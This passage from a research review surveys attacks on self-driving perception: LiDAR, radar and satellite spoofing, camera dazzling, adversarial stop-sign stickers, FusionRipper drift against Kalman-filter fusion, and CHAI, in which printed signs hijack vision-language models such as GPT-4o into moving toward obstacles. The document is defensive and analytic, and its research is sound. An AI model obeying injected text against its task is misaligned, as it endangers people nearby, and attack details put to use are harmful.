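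| Closed road | Sato and colleagues (2025) | Small self-driving vehicle with an older LiDAR | Hit an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h; stopped for a ghost wall at 15 km/h |

Only the last row involves a vehicle that drove itself, and it ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and depended on one older LiDAR. None of the trials targeted a robotaxi in service. The roadside equipment could follow a single LiDAR on a flat, straight road, and the team had to know the sensor's height beforehand. Waymo's current car has four LiDARs. The 2025 team says that several devices could work together and that usually only one LiDAR scans any given area, but they did not test this on a car with several LiDARs. They told companies that build such cars about the attack before publishing, and acknowledge that those companies may have their own countermeasures. Zhang and colleagues consider ghost objects closer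 than five metres still difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust software.

Rain could help or hinder an attack. It weakens the sensor's own pulse on the way out and the echo on the way back, whereas a false pulse crosses the rain only once. Rain also scatters the attacker's beam and adds stray points that could hide or expose a false object. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues found no earlier study that had systematically analysed how rain affects these attacks, so success rates from dry test roads may not hold in rain.

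### Defences inside the LiDAR

The adaptive attack succeeded partly because the gap between paired pulses has few possible values. *ATLAS* (2026) is a test set for perception software, with simulated ghost and hiding attacks in more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives. Its hiding attacks imitate the adaptive flood. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a LiDAR chip that picks new random parameters for every shot. The chip is meant to resist an attacker who may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters. This is the right attacker to test against, because a fingerprint that relied on keeping the design secret would fail once someone took the sensor apart.

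However, recognising a false pulse does not recover the genuine echo beneath it. A LiDAR with perfect authentication could reject every false pulse and still fail to detect a pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) addresses this by using the full waveform, the record of all the light that reached the receiver after a shot. Under jamming, the finished point cloud is close to random noise and retains almost nothing of the original scene, but the waveform may still contain the weaker true echo. If the false light is bright enough to saturate the receiver, the true echo is missing from the waveform as well.

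### False positions, mirrors and electrical interference

Some cars also use LiDAR for localization. The software slides each new point cloud over a stored map until the two fit, and the best fit gives the car's position. False points can shift the best fit to the wrong place. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) identified places where the fit was easily disrupted. In tests on ground vehicles, it produced position errors above 4.2 metres, more than a typical lane width, with all three localization methods it tried. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) used changing false points so that the attack no longer depended on the surroundings. The attack still required a LiDAR with a known scan pattern, and the paper names randomized timing and pulse signatures as likely limits.

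*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) investigated attacks that use flat mirrors placed in the environment instead of a laser. Suppose a mirror 20 metres ahead turns the beam sideways onto a wall 10 metres from the mirror. The pulse returns along the same path, and the LiDAR records a point 30 metres straight ahead, where there may be only open road. The mirror's own surface may return nothing. This is closer to an adversarial object than to spoofing, because the signal is the LiDAR's own. A fingerprint therefore offers no protection, since the echo carries the correct code.

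Interference can also enter through the electronics. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) examined electromagnetic signals that couple into a LiDAR's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts. It found that these signals could make the LiDAR malfunction despite strict compatibility testing. Such testing covers the interference expected in normal use, but a deliberate signal can be stronger or better matched to the circuit.

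### Radar

Car radar usually sends a continuous radio wave whose frequency rises steadily and then starts again. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has moved on, and the difference between the two gives the distance:

frequency difference = rate of rise × (2 × distance / speed of light).

An attacker can create a ghost object at a false distance by transmitting a matching wave with a different delay, and can give it a false speed by adding a small shift in frequency. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration by Miura and others of distance spoofing against this type of radar. Jamming raises the background noise, which hides weak echoes first, so a pedestrian is easier to hide than a lorry.

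An attacker's signal weakens less with distance than a radar echo does. The echo spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts its strength to a sixteenth, while a signal sent directly to the radar falls only to a quarter. Rain and fog hardly interfere with either. The attacker's main difficulty is timing, as it is when creating ghosts in LiDAR. The radar also works out direction from the way the wave reaches its antennas, so ghosts from a single transmitter normally appear in the direction of that transmitter. Radar designers can vary the timing and slope of the wave at random, which scatters a ghost but does not stop broadband noise. An adaptive attack can follow those variations only if it can measure and imitate each wave before the next change.

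### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver times the signals with an imprecise clock, so it has to solve for the clock error along with its three coordinates, and it needs at least four satellites to do so. For each satellite,

measured range = true distance + speed of light × clock error.

If someone delayed every satellite signal by the same amount, the receiver would treat the delay as a clock error and still calculate the right position. To change the calculated position, an attacker has to vary the delays between satellites so that they all fit one false location. The receiver can't detect such a consistent set of delays from its position calculation alone. Jamming, by contrast, makes the receiver lose its position and report the loss.

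Navigation satellites orbit more than 20,000 kilometres up and their signals are extremely weak on the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. The attacker doesn't need to aim precisely, and the range can be far greater than for laser attacks. However, a broad transmission also affects other receivers in the area, which makes the attack easier to notice. A moving car is a harder target than a parked one. If the false signals don't initially match the car's real position, its calculated position jumps. To avoid this, the attacker has to start with signals that match the real ones and then gradually shift them, which requires knowing where the car is throughout. A shift of two metres would be enough to put a car in the wrong lane if localization relied on satellites alone, but most systems also check against inertial sensors, cameras or LiDAR.

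The ordinary civilian GPS signal carries no proof of its origin. Galileo, the European system, now adds authentication codes to its civilian messages. The receiver verifies them with keys that the satellites release afterwards, so an attacker cannot invent a valid message in advance. The codes authenticate the content but do little to verify the exact arrival time, so a recording of genuine signals, rebroadcast after a short delay, can still pass. A receiver that accepts the rebroadcast calculates the position of the antenna that made the recording. Receivers with several antennas can also check the direction of the signals, since genuine ones arrive from across the sky and those from a single false transmitter all come from one direction.

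### Light aimed at cameras

A camera sensor can register only so much light. Light beyond this limit drives the output to its maximum, according to *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of sensor hardware attacks. The picture then contains a white patch with no detail, and the car misses a pedestrian or traffic light inside it. Automatic exposure can make this worse by darkening the rest of the picture to compensate for the glare. Some cameras also record infrared light, so the light source may be invisible to people nearby.

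An attacker needs a clear line of sight to the lens to dazzle a camera, and when the car is moving, the light soon moves across the picture or out of it. Bright daylight reduces the contrast, while rain can spread the glare over more of the lens. Infrared filters, a wide brightness range and other cameras with overlapping views reduce the effect, but infrared filters don't block visible light, and a strong enough source will saturate any camera. A saturated patch is easy to recognise, so the software can at least detect that it has lost part of the view. A more selective attack would have to change what the picture shows while leaving it sharp.

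### Sound and inertial sensors

The inertial sensors in a car contain tiny masses on flexible supports, and the masses move slightly when the car accelerates or rotates. Each mass and its supports vibrate strongly at certain frequencies. Sound at one of these frequencies can shake the mass even when the car is driving smoothly, making the sensor register motion that did not happen.

Fast vibration can produce false readings instead of averaging out because the electronics sample it at fixed intervals. If a sensor samples 100 times a second and the mass vibrates 1,001 times a second, each sample falls slightly later in the vibration cycle, and the readings form a slow wave of one cycle a second. If the mass vibrates exactly 1,000 times a second, every sample falls at the same point in the cycle. The vibration then looks like a constant acceleration, and the error in the estimated position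 keeps growing. A lasting shift in one direction is hard to maintain because if either rate drifts even slightly, the false acceleration begins to alternate in direction and much of the error cancels.

Xiao and colleagues describe a second method, in which wiring acts as an unintended antenna. Radio interference induces a voltage in the wire, and the circuit processes it as if it came from the sensor. Shielding reduces the interference. To protect against sound, designers can cushion the sensor and filter out fast vibrations before sampling, but according to the survey, filters let some of a very strong signal through. Distance, the car's bodywork and road vibration also weaken or mask the sound. Many of these attacks were carried out in laboratories, and an attacker typically needs to study an identical sensor first to learn which frequencies affect it.

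## Objects, markings and text that mislead the software

An attacker can also change something in the street so that the software misreads an accurate picture from the sensors. An adversarial object is a real object or marking designed to cause such an error. Most published examples are stickers and posters, but some driving software now includes models that interpret text, and researchers have begun to attack those models with ordinary printed words.

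### How a small change alters the answer

A sign classifier is a network that takes a picture of a sign and returns a score for each type of sign it has learned. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network's answer changes, although a person would still see the same sign. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, define it by two conditions. If *f* is the network, *x* the original picture and *x′* the altered one, then

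*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and distance(*x*, *x′*) < ε.

The limit ε rules out simply painting over the sign.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, can search for it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, start from the standard form of this search, which looks for the change δ that minimises

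λ‖δ‖ + *J*(*f*(*x* + δ), target).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large one, and *J* shrinks as the network's output approaches the target label. In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate which way to adjust each pixel to reduce the total, take a small step in that direction and repeat.

Very small changes to an image can be enough to mislead a network because their effects add up. A simple network might multiply each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or -0.001 and add the results to get a score. A change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to see. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.003. Real networks are more complicated, but the same effect explains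 why random camera noise rarely misleads them the way a calculated pattern can.

### Making a pattern work from a moving car

According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), early adversarial examples, whose patterns were calculated for one picture, tended to lose their effect when someone rotated or shifted the picture. As a car approaches a sign, its camera's view of the sign changes in every frame. The sign appears eight times as wide at 5 metres as at 40, and its angle and lighting also change. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that these changes led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not feasible and posed no real threat.

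Athalye and others proposed a way round the problem in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their method, called expectation over transformation, replaces the single picture with an average over many possible views:

average over *t* of *J*(*f*(*t*(*x* + δ)), target).

Each *t* is one way the pattern might appear to the camera, such as smaller, tilted or in dimmer light. At each step, the search draws a random sample of these views and adjusts the pattern to work on all of them together. The result may be less effective from any one position than a pattern made for that position, but it keeps working as the camera moves. Athalye and others also used the method to 3D-print objects that a classifier mislabelled from a range of angles.

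Eykholt and colleagues adapted the idea to road signs. They averaged over real photographs as well as simulated changes, because a simulation can miss physical effects. An attacker cannot repaint the background, so the researchers used a mask to confine the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. The pattern was plainly visible, but they shaped it to look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

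### The stop-sign experiments

Eykholt and colleagues tested their patterns on two classifiers they had built. The first was trained to recognise 17 common American signs and was right on 91% of its test pictures. When the team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tried, up to 12 metres away. The team then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 32 km/h, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The second classifier was trained mostly on German signs, and similar stickers caused errors in 87.5% of the frames.

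Other designs did less well, and stickers that imitated written graffiti succeeded from only 10 of the 15 positions. Even the better design sometimes succeeded only narrowly. From one position, the network's score was 0.37 for the speed limit sign and 0.31 for the stop sign.

These were white-box attacks, and the team cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With roughly random cropping, the American classifier reported the speed limit the team intended only about 70% of the time. A car uses a detector, a network that has to find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this difference as an objection the same year, using data that Eykholt's team had shared. Eykholt's team later adapted its method to detectors.

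Modas and colleagues warn that one pattern may work on every sign of a given type and may also mislead networks other than the one used to design it. They also describe attacks on LiDAR software that rely only on an object's shape. In one case, an object designed with full knowledge of the software went undetected 71% of the time, but objects designed without that knowledge had low success rates in a real scene. Other researchers have built objects to deceive cameras and LiDAR together.

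Road markings can mislead lane-centring software, which estimates where the lane runs and steers towards the middle. An attacker only has to shift that estimate, because if it moves half a metre to the left, the car will tend to follow. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and others, 2021) studied this, and *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper as an example of dirty-looking road patterns that mislead lane detection. The change in steering alters the camera's next view of the pattern, so the attacker has to plan for a sequence of frames.

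### Tests on cars that people can buy

The software in cars on sale is closed, so a pattern designed on a public network has to work on the car's network too. Researchers call this transfer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security symposium, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on four recent car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They listed five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but did not reveal which four they had tested.

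The team reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, one of them by Eykholt's group, and used two public networks to design the patterns. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one car that could recognise both. This gave 30 combinations of method, public network, car and type of sign, and the team drove past the pattern three times for each combination. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The attack failed all three times in 28 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when patterns designed on one research network were tested on another.

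Both successful attacks targeted stop-sign recognition in the same car. One used the method from Eykholt's group, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. A third team's method had the highest published success rate, 89.8%, and had previously worked on an unidentified commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested here. Laboratory success rates therefore poorly predicted which car an attack would fool, and in one case they understated the danger.

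Three runs per combination are too few to show that a car is safe. An attack that succeeds half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The team drove at only 8 km/h on a car park roof, on sunny afternoons. It judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so the tests did not measure braking. Since no map contains a temporary sign on a car park roof, the results don't show what would happen in a car that checks signs against a map.

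### Why a remembered sign matters

Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars store the signs they detect. They held an ordinary sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking usually keeps an object for no more than about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

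This makes hiding a sign harder, because one clear view is enough for the car to store it. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise and store a sign, and let *f*₁ to *f*ₘ be the attack's success rates in them. Hiding the sign requires success in every stretch:

hiding rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ.

An attack that makes the car see a false sign needs to succeed only once:

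false-sign rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ).

If an attacker has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, they hide a real sign only 3% of the time, because they must succeed in all five, but get a false sign accepted 97% of the time, because one success is enough. An average over all frames would be 50% in both cases.

The team applied these formulas to published attacks, using its own outdoor measurements. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the method from Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away. From these results, the formula gives a 6.6% chance that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach. For another team's method, tested on networks other than those used to design it, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for producing a false one.

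The formulas treat each stretch as independent. In practice, the same sticker in the same light may work in most stretches or in none, and hiding the sign would then be easier than the product suggests. Hiding is also easier at higher speeds, because the software has less time to store the sign. If storing it takes a full second, the software has about 13 chances over the last 30 metres at 8 km/h, but only about two at 48 km/h. An attack with a 90% chance of success in each second would hide the sign on 25% of the slow approaches and 81% of the fast ones. The car park tests may therefore have made hiding look harder than it is on a road.

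Memory also can't fully explain the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted every pattern, while the car that failed to recognise two altered stop signs had it. Differences between the recognition networks probably matter at least as much, but the makers keep these networks closed. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, although their formulas suggest that false signs would be more promising as an attack.

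Stickers can make the software read one sign as another, as in the original stop-sign experiments. The outcome depends on whether the software replaces an earlier reading of the sign with a later one. If it does, a speed-limit attack has to work when the car is close to the sign; otherwise, it has to work at the distance where the car first recognises the sign.

### Printed text as an instruction

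A vision-language model can read signs that aren't on any list of known types, which helps in unusual situations, such as when a handwritten notice says a road is closed. Burbano and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use this ability to give the car orders. They call their method CHAI, short for command hijacking against embodied AI. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

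Their driving tests used DriveLM, a research system that gives a vision-language model pictures from six cameras and a series of questions about them, such as whether there is a pedestrian. The system then produces a command such as brake or turn left. In one example, the car is waiting at a crossing while people walk in front of it, and the attacker wants it to move. The team ran the system with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, which has public weights.

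A sign with an order on it does not always work. One sign telling the car to proceed failed on GPT-4o, but another with the same word in different colours worked. CHAI searches for effective signs in two stages. In the first, another language model suggests short phrases, the team tests each one on pictures with the sign added digitally, and the language model uses the results to suggest better phrases. In the second, an optimiser varies the phrase and the colours together, keeps the combinations that succeed most often and tries more like them. This is a black-box attack, but the attacker must be able to query the target model and know the standing instructions that the system's designers give it.

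CHAI tests each sign on several pictures, for much the same reason that expectation over transformation averages over many views. In a separate test with a landing drone, signs designed for a single picture worked 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs designed for many pictures worked 73% of the time on those pictures and 71% of the time on new ones.

The table shows how often each model issued the command the attacker wanted. On DriveLM with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time on the pictures used in the search, and almost exactly as often on new ones.

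| Test | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL's lower figures do not mean that it is safer. On the new DriveLM pictures, it gave the attacker's command a third of the time even with no sign present. The sign added only about 18 percentage points, and each figure has a reported spread of about 15 points. The team thinks GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it reads text better.

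In the small-vehicle trial, another robot blocked the path of a robotic car with a front camera, so the right command was to stop. The team printed the signs, placed them on or beside the obstacle, and took photographs in different positions and lighting. The signs still worked despite shadows, camera distortion and imperfect printing. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision but concluded from the sign that it was safe to move forward. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the results with and without signs differed too much to ignore.

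The experiments tested research systems rather than production cars. The Decoder's headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, overstates the results, because the physical trial used a small robot with a general-purpose model choosing the commands. Burbano and colleagues left open how much it would help to train a model specifically for driving, including on examples of such attacks. In Waymo's hybrid system, misleading the vision-language model with a sign would be much harder to turn into an unsafe manoeuvre than changing DriveLM's answer, because the sign would still have to affect the path proposed by another component, and that path would then have to pass a separate check.

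### A wrong label and a wrong instruction

When stickers make a classifier report a speed limit instead of a stop sign, the car's list of objects contains a wrong label, which an engineer can find by comparing the list with the video. But when a model reads a sign correctly and then obeys it without good reason, every label may be right. The error is that the software gave the words too much authority, and improving its ability to read may make this error worse.

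In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in seven vision-language models. Most could read text placed on a picture, but several, including GPT-5, usually ignored it when making a plan. Both helpful and harmful instructions had more effect on the models that paid more attention to such text. The tests involved image editing and household robots, so they don't show how a car would drive.

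Calculated visual patterns also affect these models, but they may not transfer well to other models. In the same study, an almost invisible pattern designed on one model made it follow a harmful instruction in up to 94% of cases. Such patterns succeeded in at most about 14% of cases on a second model and 1% on GPT-4o. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes wordless physical camouflage intended to have a more general effect by disrupting a driving model's internal representation of the scene. Ordinary words might transfer more easily, since any model that can read will recognise them, but Burbano and colleagues designed their signs separately for each model.

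Text can also do harm without giving an order. In another of their tests, a drone searching for a Santa Cruz police car chose a civilian car falsely marked with the police force's name. The model had read the words correctly, but they led it to mislabel the car. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) investigates text that makes a model reason for longer than necessary, and in a moving car such a delay can be as bad as a wrong answer.

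### Treating text only as evidence

Many proposed remedies try to separate instructions from observations. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) states the principle that the user and the system's designer define the task, while documents and observations only supply data. Under this rule, the car would treat a notice that a bridge is closed as evidence about the bridge, not as a command.

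The easiest way to apply the rule is to add it to the model's standing instructions. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tests an instruction to treat text in images as data and never as commands. Its attacks were designed for models without this instruction, so the results do not cover attacks designed to get around it. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines a similar warning for robot arms, along with software that covers up all text before the model receives the picture. Without these defences, the success rate of printed instructions depended heavily on the model, at 27.0% with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

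Masking all text would be a poor solution on a road, where drivers need to read diversion signs and temporary speed limits. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, makes the same objection and proposes masking only text that a language model scores as suspicious. But genuine road signs are also mostly orders, so the wording alone often can't show whether a sign is legitimate. Checking who put it up is no easier. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication works when a system knows in advance whom to trust, which a car on a public street does not. The car may have to obey a hand-held sign from a road worker it has never encountered.

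Chang and colleagues give the example of three signs that all read "TURN RIGHT". One directs the car around a roadblock, one has nothing to do with its route, and one would send it off a cliff, so a car can't safely ignore every sign or obey every sign. Their solution uses one model to report the text and its surroundings, a second to judge whether the instruction makes sense, and a third to plan. With this setup, GPT-5 followed 97% of helpful instructions, up from 3.7%, and still followed none of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-VL followed only 38% of the helpful ones. The judging model can make mistakes, and an attacker who knows about it can write signs designed to pass its check.

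Evidence can also be false. The small vehicle's model apparently already treated the sign as evidence that the way was clear, so telling it to do so might not have changed its answer. The software also has to compare the words with what its cameras and other sensors detect, and an obstacle directly ahead should outweigh any claim that it is safe to proceed. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction suits its physical situation and its task. They also suggest extending certified defences, which guarantee a correct result against patches of limited size, to printed text.

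Under one cautious rule, unverified text could make a car slow down or stop but could never override a detected hazard. This would block the attack on the small vehicle and still allow the car to obey a road worker's stop sign. However, anyone with a convincing printed sign could also stop the car.

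## How combining sensors helps, and how it can be exploited

Most of the attacks described so far mislead a single sensor or network, but self-driving cars usually carry several sensors that measure the same things. Sensor fusion combines their readings into one estimate. If someone forges satellite signals, for example, LiDAR can still show which lane the car is in. How much this helps depends on the weight the software gives each sensor, and an attacker can exploit the usual way of setting those weights.

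### Weighting readings by their uncertainty

Suppose satellite positioning and LiDAR map-matching both measure how far the car is from the centre of its lane. Neither is biased, but both have random errors. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of those errors, is *S* = 0.5 metres for the satellite reading and *L* = 0.1 metres for LiDAR. The software gives the satellite reading a weight *w* and LiDAR the rest:

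estimate = *w* × satellite reading + (1 − *w*) × LiDAR reading.

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the estimate (its standard deviation squared) is

*w*²*S*² + (1 − *w*)²*L*².

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this variance as small as possible:

*w* = *L*² / (*S*² + *L*²).

This is called inverse-variance weighting because each sensor's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. Here the satellite reading gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.26, or about 4%. Adding it hardly improves on LiDAR alone, but it helps much more when LiDAR is less accurate, for instance in heavy rain or on a street that has changed since the company mapped it. If LiDAR's standard deviation rises to 1 metre, the satellite weight becomes 1 / 1.25 = 80%, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, less than half that of LiDAR alone.

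Both weights are the best possible when the errors are accidental. But a forged satellite reading gets the same weight as a genuine one, so a false offset of one metre moves the estimate by 4 centimetres in good conditions and by 80 centimetres in bad ones.

### The Kalman filter and its consistency check

The Kalman filter applies this weighting again and again as the car moves. It first predicts the new position *x* from the old one and the motion that the inertial sensors measured. It also increases the variance *P* of its estimate a little, to allow for errors in the measured motion. When a new position reading *z* with variance *R* arrives, the filter calculates

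*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*),

new estimate = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*),

new variance = (1 − *K*)*P*.

The Kalman gain *K* is the weight given to the new reading when it is combined with the prediction, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Full filters use matrices to track speed and heading as well. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that 14 of 18 recent papers on fused localization at leading robotics conferences used a Kalman filter.

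The formula for the new variance does not include the reading *z*, so a false reading, once accepted, shrinks the filter's computed uncertainty just as much as a genuine one does.

To keep out wild readings, most filters compare each one with the prediction before using it. The difference should have a standard deviation of √(*P* + *R*), and a filter with a three-standard-deviation check rejects anything more than three times that far away. The largest shift that a false reading can cause in one step without failing the check is then

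3 × *K* × √(*P* + *R*).

The table applies this to the example, with LiDAR supplying the prediction and the false reading coming from the satellite receiver.

| | LiDAR precise | LiDAR uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of LiDAR | 0.1 m | 1 m |
| Weight of the satellite reading | 4% | 80% |
| Largest difference that passes the check | 1.5 m | 3.4 m |
| Largest undetected shift in one step | 6 cm | 2.7 m |

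A tenfold increase in LiDAR's uncertainty makes the possible shift about 45 times larger, because the false reading gets more weight and the check also becomes looser. Tightening the check to the limit that Shen and colleagues describe as usual, which is about two standard deviations, would reduce the possible shift from 2.7 metres to about 1.8, but it would also reject one genuine reading in 20.

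Even after LiDAR recovers, it may not be able to correct the error. The false reading leaves the filter's estimate 2.7 metres off, with a stated standard deviation of only 0.45 metres. If the next LiDAR reading is precise again, the check allows it to differ from the estimate by up to 3 × √(0.45² + 0.1²), or about 1.4 metres. The correct reading is 2.7 metres away, so the filter rejects it.

### FusionRipper

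Shen and colleagues found this effect in the localization software of Baidu's Apollo, which each second combines one satellite reading with five LiDAR readings and many inertial ones. Its published average error is 5.4 centimetres. The team searched for the sequence of false satellite readings that would cause the largest sideways error within ten seconds. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the largest error they could cause was 7.6 centimetres, because LiDAR corrected each small shift before the next false reading arrived.

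The results were different on a real four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California. In 71% of the ten-second windows, even the worst attack caused an error of less than 50 centimetres, so fusion usually protected the car. But in 14% of the windows, the error grew exponentially and passed two metres, and the filter eventually rejected the LiDAR readings as outliers. The team called this the take-over effect. It was most closely linked to high uncertainty in the filter at the start of the window and high uncertainty reported by LiDAR during it.

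An attacker cannot read these uncertainties from outside the car, but in the team's attack, FusionRipper, the attacker infers them from how the car drives. The attacker follows the car and forges satellite signals that place it slightly to one side of its true position. Usually the car hardly reacts. If it drifts towards the edge of its lane, the filter is probably giving the satellite readings a large weight, so the attacker quickly increases the false offset. The car moves in the opposite direction to the offset, because if the software places the car too far to the right, it steers left to correct the supposed error.

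The team tested the attack on six recordings, one from Apollo and five from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. It counted a run as successful if the position error was large enough to take the car off the road (0.9 metres on local roads and 1.9 on highways) or into oncoming traffic (2.4 and 2.9 metres). When the attack could last two minutes, the success rate in every recording was at least 97% for leaving the road and 91.3% for entering oncoming traffic. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. The attack relied on both stages. On the Apollo recording, the full attack took the car off the road in 98% of runs, compared with 14.1% for a constant offset alone and 10.1% for a growing offset without the waiting stage.

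The team got these rates by trying many combinations of attack settings on each recording and reporting the best result for that recording. When it chose the settings on four of the KAIST recordings and tested them on the fifth, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The runs were also not independent. They started at successive satellite readings in recordings a few minutes long, so many could exploit the same vulnerable moment.

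Other choices made the attack harder than it might be in practice. The team picked the local KAIST recordings on which the filter was most certain of its position. Those recordings lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR software needs, so the team gave the filter perfect LiDAR positions instead.

FusionRipper also relies on assumptions that nobody has tested together on a road. The attacker has to know the car's position to within centimetres while following it, and the receiver has to accept the false positions and report ordinary uncertainty for them. Tripling the expected position errors reduced the success rates on the Apollo recording to 84.3% and 74.2%. The car has to steer by localization alone, without noticing that it is crossing a lane line. In a simulator, the complete Apollo system did this and hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The team did not attack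 a real car, and it could not tell whether companies such as Waymo use a filter with the same weakness.

### Checking the position against the lane

A camera that detects lane lines could reveal the drift. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that compares the filter's estimate of the car's sideways position with the camera's measurement of its position between the lines. Under attack, the two positions move in opposite directions, because the filter's estimate follows the false offset while the car steers away from it.

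The defence detected all 562 simulated attacks on four recordings and raised no false alarms in normal driving. On average it reacted before the error reached half a metre. The team had tuned the alarm on those same recordings, which inflates the result, but a separate night drive of about 25 kilometres also produced no errors.

Detecting the attack was not enough to stop it. On one highway recording, when the car braked hard after the alarm but kept steering by the false position, the attack still succeeded in more than 75% of cases. The full defence also uses the camera for steering while the car stops, and gives less weight to whichever source is pushing the car further sideways. With this change, the car stopped within its lane every time.

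The team also tested the defence on a full-sized vehicle in a car park, at up to 4 metres per second. Without the defence, the vehicle drifted 2.59 metres before someone stopped it; with the defence, it stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane's centre. But the team inserted the false positions in software and took the lane lines from the map instead of a camera. The trial therefore shows that the stopping method works, but provides little evidence about spoofing or lane detection on a real road.

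An adaptive attacker who knew the alarm's threshold could cause an error of 0.7 metres without setting it off. If he also knew where the camera would misjudge the lane, he could reach 1.14 metres on local roads and 1.29 on highways. The 2023 paper treats this as safe because it sets the attacker's goal on local roads at 1.3 metres. But 1.14 metres would be enough to leave the road by the FusionRipper study's figure of 0.9 metres. Such an attacker would need nearly perfect knowledge and control, which the 2023 paper describes as very unrealistic. The paper did not test a simultaneous attack on the lane lines and the satellite signals.

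Later work suggests that numerical checks alone will not catch a careful attacker. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) notes that false positions can pass if they match the car's real movements and follow the road network. It also names a second attack on fused localization, Ghost Navigator, published in 2025. *SSD* (2025), a study of drones, describes how the Kalman gain can rise during manoeuvres, which amplifies the effect of false satellite readings. Manoeuvres are visible, so an attacker might not have to wait for signs that the system is vulnerable, though a car's filter may respond differently from a drone's.

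### Misleading camera and LiDAR together

Fusion in perception has to combine objects as well as positions. In early fusion, the software merges raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image before a network detects objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces a separate list of objects, and a further step matches the lists.

The rule a car uses to match camera and LiDAR detections can make it harder to hide a real object or to create a ghost object, but not both. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of misleading the camera and an independent 50% chance of misleading LiDAR. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, hiding a real object succeeds only 25% of the time, because the attack has to work on both sensors, while creating a ghost object succeeds 75% of the time, because it has to work on only one. If the car requires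 both sensors to agree, hiding a real object succeeds 75% of the time and creating a ghost object 25%.

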